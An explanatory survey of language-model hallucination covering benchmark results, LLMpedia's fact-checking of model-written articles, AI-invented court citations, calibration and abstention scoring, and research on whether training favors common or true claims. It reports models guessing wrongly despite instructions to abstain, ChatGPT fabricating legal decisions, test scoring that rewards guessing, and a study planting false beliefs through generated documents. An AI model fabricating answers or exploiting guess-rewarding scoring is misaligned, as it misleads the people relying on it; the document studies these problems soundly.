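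The hallucination rate is the share of a model's responses that were not correct in which it gave a wrong answer, which differs from the chance that a given answer is wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, with an accuracy of 16%. Of every 100 responses, 84 were not correct, and 26% of those, or about 22, were wrong answers. With 16 right answers and 22 wrong ones, about 58% of its definite answers were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5. Haiku's definite answers were therefore no more reliable than GPT-5's, though it gave fewer than half as many.

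### A year of progress

Models improve so fast that tests of this kind soon become too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes models nearing the top score within months on tests meant to stay hard for years. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced AA-Omniscience with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors. It also changed the grading model. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

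By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the new version at its highest setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Scores on the original questions had already risen substantially. Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 26 in the spring of 2026, compared with 4.8 for the best model the previous November. The trend is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Artificial Analysis selected questions that were hard for the models of the time, which puts those models at a disadvantage that later ones do not share. But this is unlikely to explain a rise from a third of answers right to four-fifths on a harder test.

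The two figures for Fable 5.2 also show how often it was wrong. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions, so

wrong answers = 79 − 67 = 12 per 100.

Per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gave 79 correct answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 responses with no definite answer. Its hallucination rate, the share of responses that were wrong answers among those that were not correct, was therefore about 57% (12 of 21). Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The same method gives 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus at launch, close to the published 48%. When Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer, even though its instructions said that abstaining was better. Still, 87% of its definite answers were right (79 of 91).

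Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, about 4% at its medium setting. It therefore gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, a third as many as Fable 5.2, but it also gave fewer right answers. Versions of Fable 5.2 had the three highest net scores, the lowest of which was 64. With its 4% hallucination rate, Gemini 4 Carbon would have beaten that score if its accuracy had been above about 66%.

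Which of the two models is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Gemini 4 Carbon answered 60% of questions correctly, then at a hallucination rate of 4% it would give 1.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. If each wrong answer cancels the benefit of k right ones, the other model scores 79 − 12k and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 − 1.6k, so Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead when k is above about 1.8. Someone checking a drug dose would surely set k much higher, while someone doing a crossword might not.

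However, a model can have a low hallucination rate without storing much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, with only about 1.7 billion weights.

Artificial Analysis has published no human score for AA-Omniscience, so we cannot say whether 79% is better than a specialist would do. The questions are meant to be answerable only by experts in the field, and no one is an expert in all 42 topics. A fair comparison would need a separate group of experts for each topic, answering from memory and free to abstain. The closest human scores come from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, though these test reasoning as well as memory. Experts with doctorates answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with web access.

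### When a model chooses its own subjects

In the GPTKB approach, a model states facts as triples, and its own answers supply the next subjects. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) extended this approach to whole encyclopedia articles written from memory. GPT-5-mini started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and followed the links in its own articles until it had written about a million. Two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote about 120,000 each. Some smaller collections brought the total to about 1.3 million.

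To check samples of these articles, GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to ten claims from each. It compared them with evidence that Saeed and Razniewski's program had found by searching for the subject's name alone, so that nothing in the article could influence the search. If the evidence supports s claims, contradicts r and leaves u undecided, then

true rate = s / (s + r + u), false rate = r / (s + r + u), precision = s / (s + r).

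Of 1,000 randomly chosen articles by GPT-5-mini, 567 were on subjects that Wikipedia covers. In those articles, 68.4% of claims were true, 1.2% were false, and 30.5% were unverifiable, meaning that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted them. The table shows how the results varied with distance from Vannevar Bush and with the source of evidence. For the last two rows, Saeed and Razniewski excluded Wikipedia and took evidence from 133 selected web domains, such as government sites and academic publishers.

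| Articles by GPT-5-mini | Evidence | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link from the start (10 subjects) | Wikipedia | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three links away | Wikipedia | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six links away | Wikipedia | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random sample | Selected websites | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Subjects missing from Wikipedia | Selected websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

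The true rate of 68.4% is more than 21 points below GPT-5-mini's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. This is partly because a multiple-choice question shows the right answer among the options, where it can be guessed. Exam writers also choose facts with settled answers, whereas a model writing freely soon reaches subjects that few people have written about.

But most of the difference comes from how missing evidence affects the two scores. An exam has a key for every question, so each answer is either right or wrong. In *LLMpedia*, a true claim that Wikipedia omits lowers the true rate as much as a false one. Among the claims that could be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia, precision was 97.1%, higher than typical exam scores.

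Between 68.4% and 98.9% of the claims in the random sample were therefore true, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones were true. Saeed and Razniewski argue in *LLMpedia* that the problem is coverage rather than hallucination, since the false rate stayed at or below 2% however far the model got from its starting point. One example that supports this view is an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia confirmed four of its ten claims and left six undecided, and the selected websites confirmed five of those six.

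On the other hand, an encyclopedia rarely contradicts an invented detail, because it does not list the prizes a scientist never won or the committees she never joined, so such fabrications are usually counted as unverifiable rather than false. They are also most likely on obscure subjects, where Smith and colleagues found that models' scholarly references were least accurate. In *LLMPEDIA*, a later and more cautious paper about the public website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) accept that an unverifiable claim may be either obscure knowledge or a plausible hallucination, and that some of the subjects may not exist.

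The 1.2% false rate is also uncertain. A human annotator reviewed 129 of GPT-4.1-nano's verdicts and agreed with 88–94% of those in the "supported" and "insufficient" categories. Errors at that rate would have little effect on the 68.4% supported rate but could greatly change the false rate. If 2% of the claims marked as supported were really false, the false rate would more than double.

GPT-5-mini did better on well-known subjects. On the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles, its true rate was 86.0% and its false rate was 0.8%. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, had a true rate of 79.1% and a false rate of 1.8%, although its wording was much closer to Wikipedia's.

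In a trial on 500 articles, raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning from minimal to low reduced precision from 94.7% to 90.7%. Saeed and Razniewski report that the longer reasoning added speculative detail. Calderon and colleagues, however, found that reasoning helps a model recall a particular fact. A model writing an article can add more than the single fact it would look for when answering a question.

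### Invented cases in court

Court records show that in 2023, two New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT's answers without checking them when researching a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. They filed a document citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

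Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, tracks court decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually invented citations. It also includes a few cases in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The count rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Hicks notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

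The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and thinks hallucinations in court filings are not a major problem overall.

The decline may be smaller than it appears, because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. His database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, but it now has 944 from before 2026, in addition to 1,390 from 2026. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. There is also some evidence against his explanation. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* compares successive GPT models and finds no consistent fall in their rates of legal hallucination.

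These counts also cannot show how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings drew on AI, and the database omits any false citation that a lawyer caught before filing or that a court never noticed. Some errors are particularly easy to miss, such as the citations Princeton CITP describes that lead to a real case, but not the one named. A clerk who checks only that the reference exists would not catch them.

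## Whether a model knows what it does not know

A model that lacks a fact does little harm if it answers "I don't know." OpenAI researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of their colleagues, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. To avoid such answers, a model needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right, and it has to decline to answer when that likelihood is low.

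### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A well-calibrated model gets about 80 of every 100 answers right when it states 80% confidence. A model abstains when it declines to answer or says it does not know.

Suppose that a model answers ten questions and gives its confidence each time.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
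|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Result | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Four of the five answers at 90% were right, which is 80%, so the gap is 10 points. Two of the five at 60% were right, which is 40%, a gap of 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

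(5/10 × 10) + (5/10 × 20) = 15 points.

Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better:

(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225.

If the model had stated 60% every time, its calibration would have been perfect, since six of the ten answers were right. But nobody could have used those numbers to decide which answers to check. The Brier score would have been slightly worse, at 0.24, because it also reflects discrimination, the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

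A model can have good calibration and discrimination and still answer every question, including ones it will almost certainly get wrong. Abstaining on every question would prevent errors but make the model useless. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use two extreme cases to show that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, but 100% calibration error if they are all right, even though it then never hallucinates.

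*I-CALM* (2026) notes that much research on abstention uses questions that have no answer or are too vague to answer. A question about a real person's birthday is different because it has an answer, and the model has to recognize that it does not know that answer.

### Why a base model gets some facts wrong

A base model has been through pretraining but not post-training. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model has to make up some facts even if everything in its training text is true. Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

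1. **Estimate how many facts are missing.** Suppose that the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and that 200 of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. Take out one statement at random and compare it with the other 999. There is a 20% chance that its birthday is not among them. The next birthday statement that somebody writes therefore has about a 20% chance of being new to the model. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.
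2. **Match the training text.** A calibrated base model produces statements about as often as people write them. So about 20% of the birthday statements it produces should also be ones it has not seen.
3. **Count the wrong dates.** The model has no way to tell which unseen birthdays are true, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Nearly all of that 20% will be false.

The birthdays that appear once are not themselves the ones that the model gets wrong. Their number only shows how many others are missing.

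In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here M is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false statements of the same kind, and n is the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala give the example of who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. Such facts have so many false versions that the third term is almost zero. For birthdays, however, it is about 300/364, or 0.82, so the formula gives no useful limit.

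The 2026 theorem of Kalai and colleagues solves this problem, and also allows for questions and for training text that contains abstentions:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, and the model has 100 million training examples and no miscalibration, the result is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so the model would give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time.

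Both theorems assume that the training examples are independent samples from an unchanging world. Kalai and Vempala also assume that the training text gives no clue which unseen facts are true, and that all unseen facts are about equally likely to come up. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the last assumption, the error term grows with the size of the training collection until the bound is uninformative.

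The theorems also don't explain some hallucinations. Writers mention most published books and articles many times, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models often invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be a cause, which fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models give better references.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on very simple models that predict each item in a film record, such as an actor or director, from the item before it. Each model learned from 10,000 records. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the theorem because the models' miscalibration also rose.

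They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them overconfident by repeating 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate of T5-small, an older Google model, fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions hardly changed. In two versions of GPT-2, the rate fell by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early in training. Repetition at the end made those models hallucinate more. The experiments support the link between calibration and hallucination, but they don't yet offer a dependable way to reduce hallucination.

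### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because developers choose models and training methods by their test scores, and most tests reward guessing. When a test scores only accuracy, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations may get a 5 or 6.

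They propose that each question should state the penalty for a wrong answer. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the penalty has to be

L = t / (1 − t).

At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect to score

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is above 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

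Under this rule, the model with ten answers should give only the five at 90% confidence. With four right and one wrong, it would score 4 − 3 = 1 point. Giving all ten, with six right and four wrong, would score 6 − 12 = −6, and giving none would score 0. If wrong answers carried no penalty, giving all ten would score 6 and giving only the five would score 4.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table gives accuracy and the net score (correct answers minus wrong answers) per 100 questions. For the last two columns, each question stated how the test would score wrong answers and abstentions.

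| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check | Net score, rule stated | Net score, rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The check lowered accuracy but raised the net score for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the rule also helped on its own, especially for Grok 4, which means the models had some ability to withhold answers but did not use it by default.

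They used it poorly when wrong answers carried larger penalties. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Claude Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of about 57% on AA-Omniscience, where the instructions favor abstaining, which suggests that telling a model about the stakes is still not enough to keep it from guessing.

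The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a method that reduces errors, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from such scores. Measuring that would require training similar models for different tests. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, and that a model can express doubt in other ways, such as "I would guess".

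### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Many people have concluded that language models will always hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, says that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination. Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, although their paper's title seems to support that conclusion.

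The confusion comes from two meanings of calibration. In the theorem, a model is calibrated if it produces statements about as often as they occur in real text. In everyday use, it is calibrated if its stated confidence is accurate. Suppose a base model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability. Those probabilities are reasonable, but if the model has to pick a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A system with the same probabilities could say "I don't know" whenever no date reaches 50%, which would avoid the error and keep its stated confidence just as accurate. But it would no longer imitate the training text, so the theorem would not apply to it.

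OpenAI's 2025 paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to the broader claim, it describes a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The program could answer what it covers, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Post-training can, however, worsen calibration. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

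The counterexample shows that hallucination is not strictly inevitable, but few people would accept a fixed list of answers in place of a chatbot. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines this limitation using computability theory. If a program has to answer yes or no to every question in a sufficiently expressive language, some of its answers must be wrong. It can avoid all errors by abstaining on every question, but there is still a trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a large set of questions.

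For everyday facts, the size of that trade-off depends on how well a model can identify the questions it would get wrong. Training can affect how often it abstains, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports fewer wrong answers after moderate rewards for abstaining. But a model that abstains on questions it would have answered correctly loses those answers without reducing its errors.

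### How well confidence predicts errors

GPT-5-mini abstained selectively on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues gave it the questions once without special instructions and once telling it to always make its best guess.

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When told to guess, the model answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had chosen to give. This means it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. But more than half of the answers it chose to give were also wrong, so its judgment about when to answer was useful but not good. The instruction to guess also moved it from below o4-mini to above it, as o4-mini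 scored 20.6% without instructions and 20.2% when told to guess.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number gives mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that answers at random and states its true odds of being right. Two models beat the human tester, but one person is too small a sample to represent people in general. Results generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

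ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was extremely overconfident on a much harder task, predicting whether it could resolve open conjectures in geometry. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked it how likely it was to resolve each of 87 conjectures, and then had it try. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093, though nobody could have known that figure in advance. Predicting success at new mathematics is different from judging whether one remembers a date, and a model has seen few examples of the former, so calibration on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones.

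The confidence that small models state is often almost no guide to whether they are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which models with 3–9 billion weights reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may reflect a learned way of speaking, and that people may trust a precise number too much, even from a model whose calibration is good on average.

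### Signals inside the model

A model's internal computations may show whether it knows an answer better than its words do. For example, a model is less certain when it spreads probability over many possible next tokens than when one token dominates. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that this spread separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does. It also cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, who found that models represent calibration and stated confidence along unrelated directions in their internal states. This could explain why a model can sound sure even when its internal states contain a useful signal of doubt.

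*Truth in Contrast* (2026) also uses token probabilities, comparing those a model assigns to the same claim under factual and non-factual conditions. This greatly improved calibration. But in languages with less training text, neither this method nor its competitors could separate true claims from false ones well, so good calibration is of little use there, as with the model that gives 60% every time.

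Other researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect errors from a model's internal states. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) did this for claims that the text given to the model did not support. A probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B reached an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 on news summaries, but only 0.70 on a set of artificial contradictions. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that are real errors with the share of real errors that the probe flags. The model was given the relevant text in both tests, so these scores do not show that a probe can find errors in answers given from memory.

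*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that how well a model's factual errors can be detected depends largely on their origin. Some wrong answers have no real connection to the question, while others follow an association the model learned in training, as may have happened when GPT-3 gave Warrington as the town where Turing died. The study measured detection by the chance that a method ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For errors based on associations, existing methods scored only about 0.48–0.69 on Meta's LLaMA.

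The study's explanation is that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A probe may therefore detect when a model is making up an unfamiliar person's birthday but miss when it is repeating a mistake that appeared often in its training data.

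## Whether a model learns the commonest claim or the true one

A simple argument suggests that errors common in the training text should be hard to avoid as well as hard to detect:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text.
2. How often a claim appears in that text depends on how often people repeat it.
3. Repetition is weak evidence that a claim is true.
4. A model's favored answer is therefore the popular one, whether or not it is true.

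### Checking the premises

The claim that pretraining matches the text has a firm basis. Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer a question give answer A and 30% give answer B. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average loss (the penalty that pretraining reduces) is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer will then give A every time, so a 70% majority in the text becomes 100% of the answers. But the probability also depends on the words that come before, so what matters is how common a claim is in similar contexts. Post-training can change the answer too.

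How often a claim appears in training data is a poor guide to what people believe, because developers filter the text and many pages are copies of one document. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for errors in European Union laws that the EU had since corrected. Of 2,082 testable errors in a legal training dataset, 95.5% were uncorrected. At least 124 such errors appeared on ordinary web pages, 113 of them outside EU websites. The sites had probably copied the law as first published.

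Copying also makes repetition weak evidence. Suppose that websites are right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that both answers are initially equally likely. If ten websites reach the same answer independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 7 to 3. Unless developers remove the copies, the model trains on the answer ten times in both cases.

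The argument predicts errors where a false claim is more common than the true one. It does not imply that models are usually wrong, because the true claim is the most common one for most everyday facts. The prediction may fail if mistakes differ from one another while true answers agree, or if a model learns more from some sources than from others.

### Random and coherent errors

People who get a date wrong often give different wrong dates, so the right date can be the most common answer even when most texts are wrong. If 40 texts give the right date and 60 are spread evenly over 12 wrong dates, each wrong date appears only five times. A model that learns the right date in this case is consistent with the popularity argument. The argument would be weaker if models favored the truth even when right and wrong answers were equally common overall. That could happen because right answers, unlike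 random mistakes, follow shared rules.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. One problem was to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, the errors were random, so the wrong answer might be 2x + 11. In the other, the errors were coherent, meaning they followed one consistent false rule. If the rule is to multiply only the first term in the brackets, the wrong answer is always 2x + 5.

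The usual test compares the probabilities of the correct solution and one wrong solution. This flatters the model when there are many possible mistakes. The random errors could take 12 forms per problem on average. A model that gave half its probability to the correct solution and divided the other half equally among 12 mistakes would give each mistake about 4%. The correct solution would beat any one of them easily, although right and wrong were level overall. Krestnikov therefore added up every mistake that the program could have produced:

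aggregate share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(mistake 1) + P(mistake 2) + …]

A model that only matched the frequencies in its training text would score 50%, however many forms the mistakes could take.

| Weights | Random errors: comparisons won by the correct solution | Random errors: aggregate share | Coherent errors: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
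| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest model gave the correct solution a share of probability 9 points above its frequency in the training text. The smaller models showed no such preference, even though the correct solution won most of the one-to-one comparisons. Small models assign some probability to solutions they have never seen, so their low shares don't show that they favored the mistakes and could hide a small preference for the truth. In a related experiment with no errors in the training text, the correct solution got 99.7% from the largest model but only 64.1% from the smallest. On a second, differently built collection of problems, its share was already 57.6% at 12 million weights and was 59.4% at 86 million.

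With coherent errors, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. The shares fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

Frequency had a strong effect on coherent errors. The smallest model favored the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. These comparisons are fair because each problem had only one possible wrong solution. Random errors had to outnumber correct solutions by much more to have a similar effect. When there were four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the proportions in the text would give the correct solution 20%, but the 86-million-weight model gave it 36%, or 31% among solutions of equal length.

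The kind of error also affected the models' written answers. After training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the largest model solved 52.8% of new problems when the errors were random and 35.5% when they were coherent. Part of this gap arises because random errors are spread over many different wrong answers, so the correct answer only has to be more likely than each of them separately.

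### Why random errors lose

Krestnikov first explained the results by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store it. A few rules of mathematics generate all the correct solutions, while random mistakes have to be stored one by one. If this explanation were right, a model should give less probability to false rules that take more bits to store.

To test whether the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the falsehood, Krestnikov used a false rule that added a number from a table to a product, and lengthened the table from 1 entry to 64. In models with 86 million weights, the correct solution's share against the one mistake in the training text rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, as the compression explanation predicts. But its aggregate share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%, because the models had not fully learned the longer tables and spread their probability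 over more wrong answers. A test that mixed several false rules had the same flaw. Going from one rule to two raised the percentage of comparisons that the correct solution won from 47% to 79%, but left its aggregate share at 48%. In the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov withdraws that claim and keeps compression only as a possible interpretation.

The table with a single entry is also the one exception to the finding on coherent errors. It always adds the same number, so it is a consistent false rule, yet the figure for the correct solution was still 55.6% at 86 million weights and 62.6% at 3.5 million. This may be because the rule makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

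The outcome was easier to predict from whether a model could learn which mistake would appear. Krestnikov tested this on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong solutions, and Krestnikov varied only the method of choosing among them. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the mistake. The table gives the results at 474 million weights.

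| How the training text chose the mistake | Aggregate share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers, which the models never learned | 54.8% |
| By three digits | 48.8% |
| By two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |

The correct solution had an advantage only when the models could not predict the mistake. The random-choice version stayed above 50% and the one-digit version stayed below it in models of up to 3.08 billion weights. The correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared with the chosen mistake alone, so the 43.4% does not mean that the models had switched to the falsehood. The low share might also reflect weaker arithmetic, because the models in the different versions did not train on the same problems.

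Small models trained on mathematics can show what next-word prediction does by itself when frequency, style and subject are held equal, but not how a commercial model treats a disputed claim about history or medicine. Mathematics is also unusually favorable to the truth, because a few rules generate every right answer. Birthdays follow no such rules, so a true date has no similar advantage over a false one. When Krestnikov changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for example by always replacing France with Japan, the models did not favor the original. The result for random name changes cannot be interpreted, because there were too many possible wrong versions to add up.

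Larger models have learned more facts that a falsehood could contradict. Krestnikov found a hint that this matters. When the problems included checks against other kinds of mathematics, the smallest model favored the correct solution over the coherent error in 71% of comparisons, up from 47%. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on generated documents that supported invented facts. Plausible falsehoods usually survived challenges, but those that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were fragile. More knowledge therefore seems to protect a model against claims that conflict with much of what it has learned, but less against a false detail that fits.

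### Learning which sources to believe

A health agency and a conspiracy website may write about the same vaccine, but they differ in style and in what else they claim. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to group such sources into truthful and untruthful "personas". A model could then give a true answer that is rare in its training text if the context resembled the writing of truthful sources.

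Researchers tested Alpaca, an early chatbot model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. A probe given only the model's internal state after the question could predict whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 0.65. Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised its rate of truthful answers on unrelated questions from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the rate to 10% according to the automatic judge. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer data brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain.

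Since the fine-tuning could not have taught the model the facts it needed for the new questions, it must have changed which of its available answers the model gave. Joshi and colleagues concede, though, that the model may have learned something shallower than truthfulness, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

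Joshi and colleagues found clearer evidence about the training text in an experiment with invented arithmetic. They made up several writers, each of whom used each operation in either a true or a false sense. When some writers were truthful about every operation, a small model also gave true answers for a truthful writer on an operation that writer had never used in training. When each writer was truthful about different operations, the model gave false answers even for the most truthful writer. A model can therefore learn to tell sources apart in this way only if some of them are reliable across subjects.

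Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out why prediction might reward such learning. If a page has already called the moon landing a hoax, its next claim is more likely to be false too. Suppose that a share ρ of pages contain only true claims and the rest only random ones. With many possible false claims, a model that can tell the two kinds of page apart saves

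−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

when it predicts the next claim. This is 1 bit if half the pages are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, small models learned to tell them apart, though only long after they had memorized the facts. In Llama 3 8B, two false sentences before a question made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable than two true ones did.

However, a "true" claim in this theory is the one that appears most often in training for a given subject. The evidence from real text is also limited. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labeled false clustered in the same news articles about twice as often as expected by chance. But those labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a correct report that a concert did not take place counts as "false".

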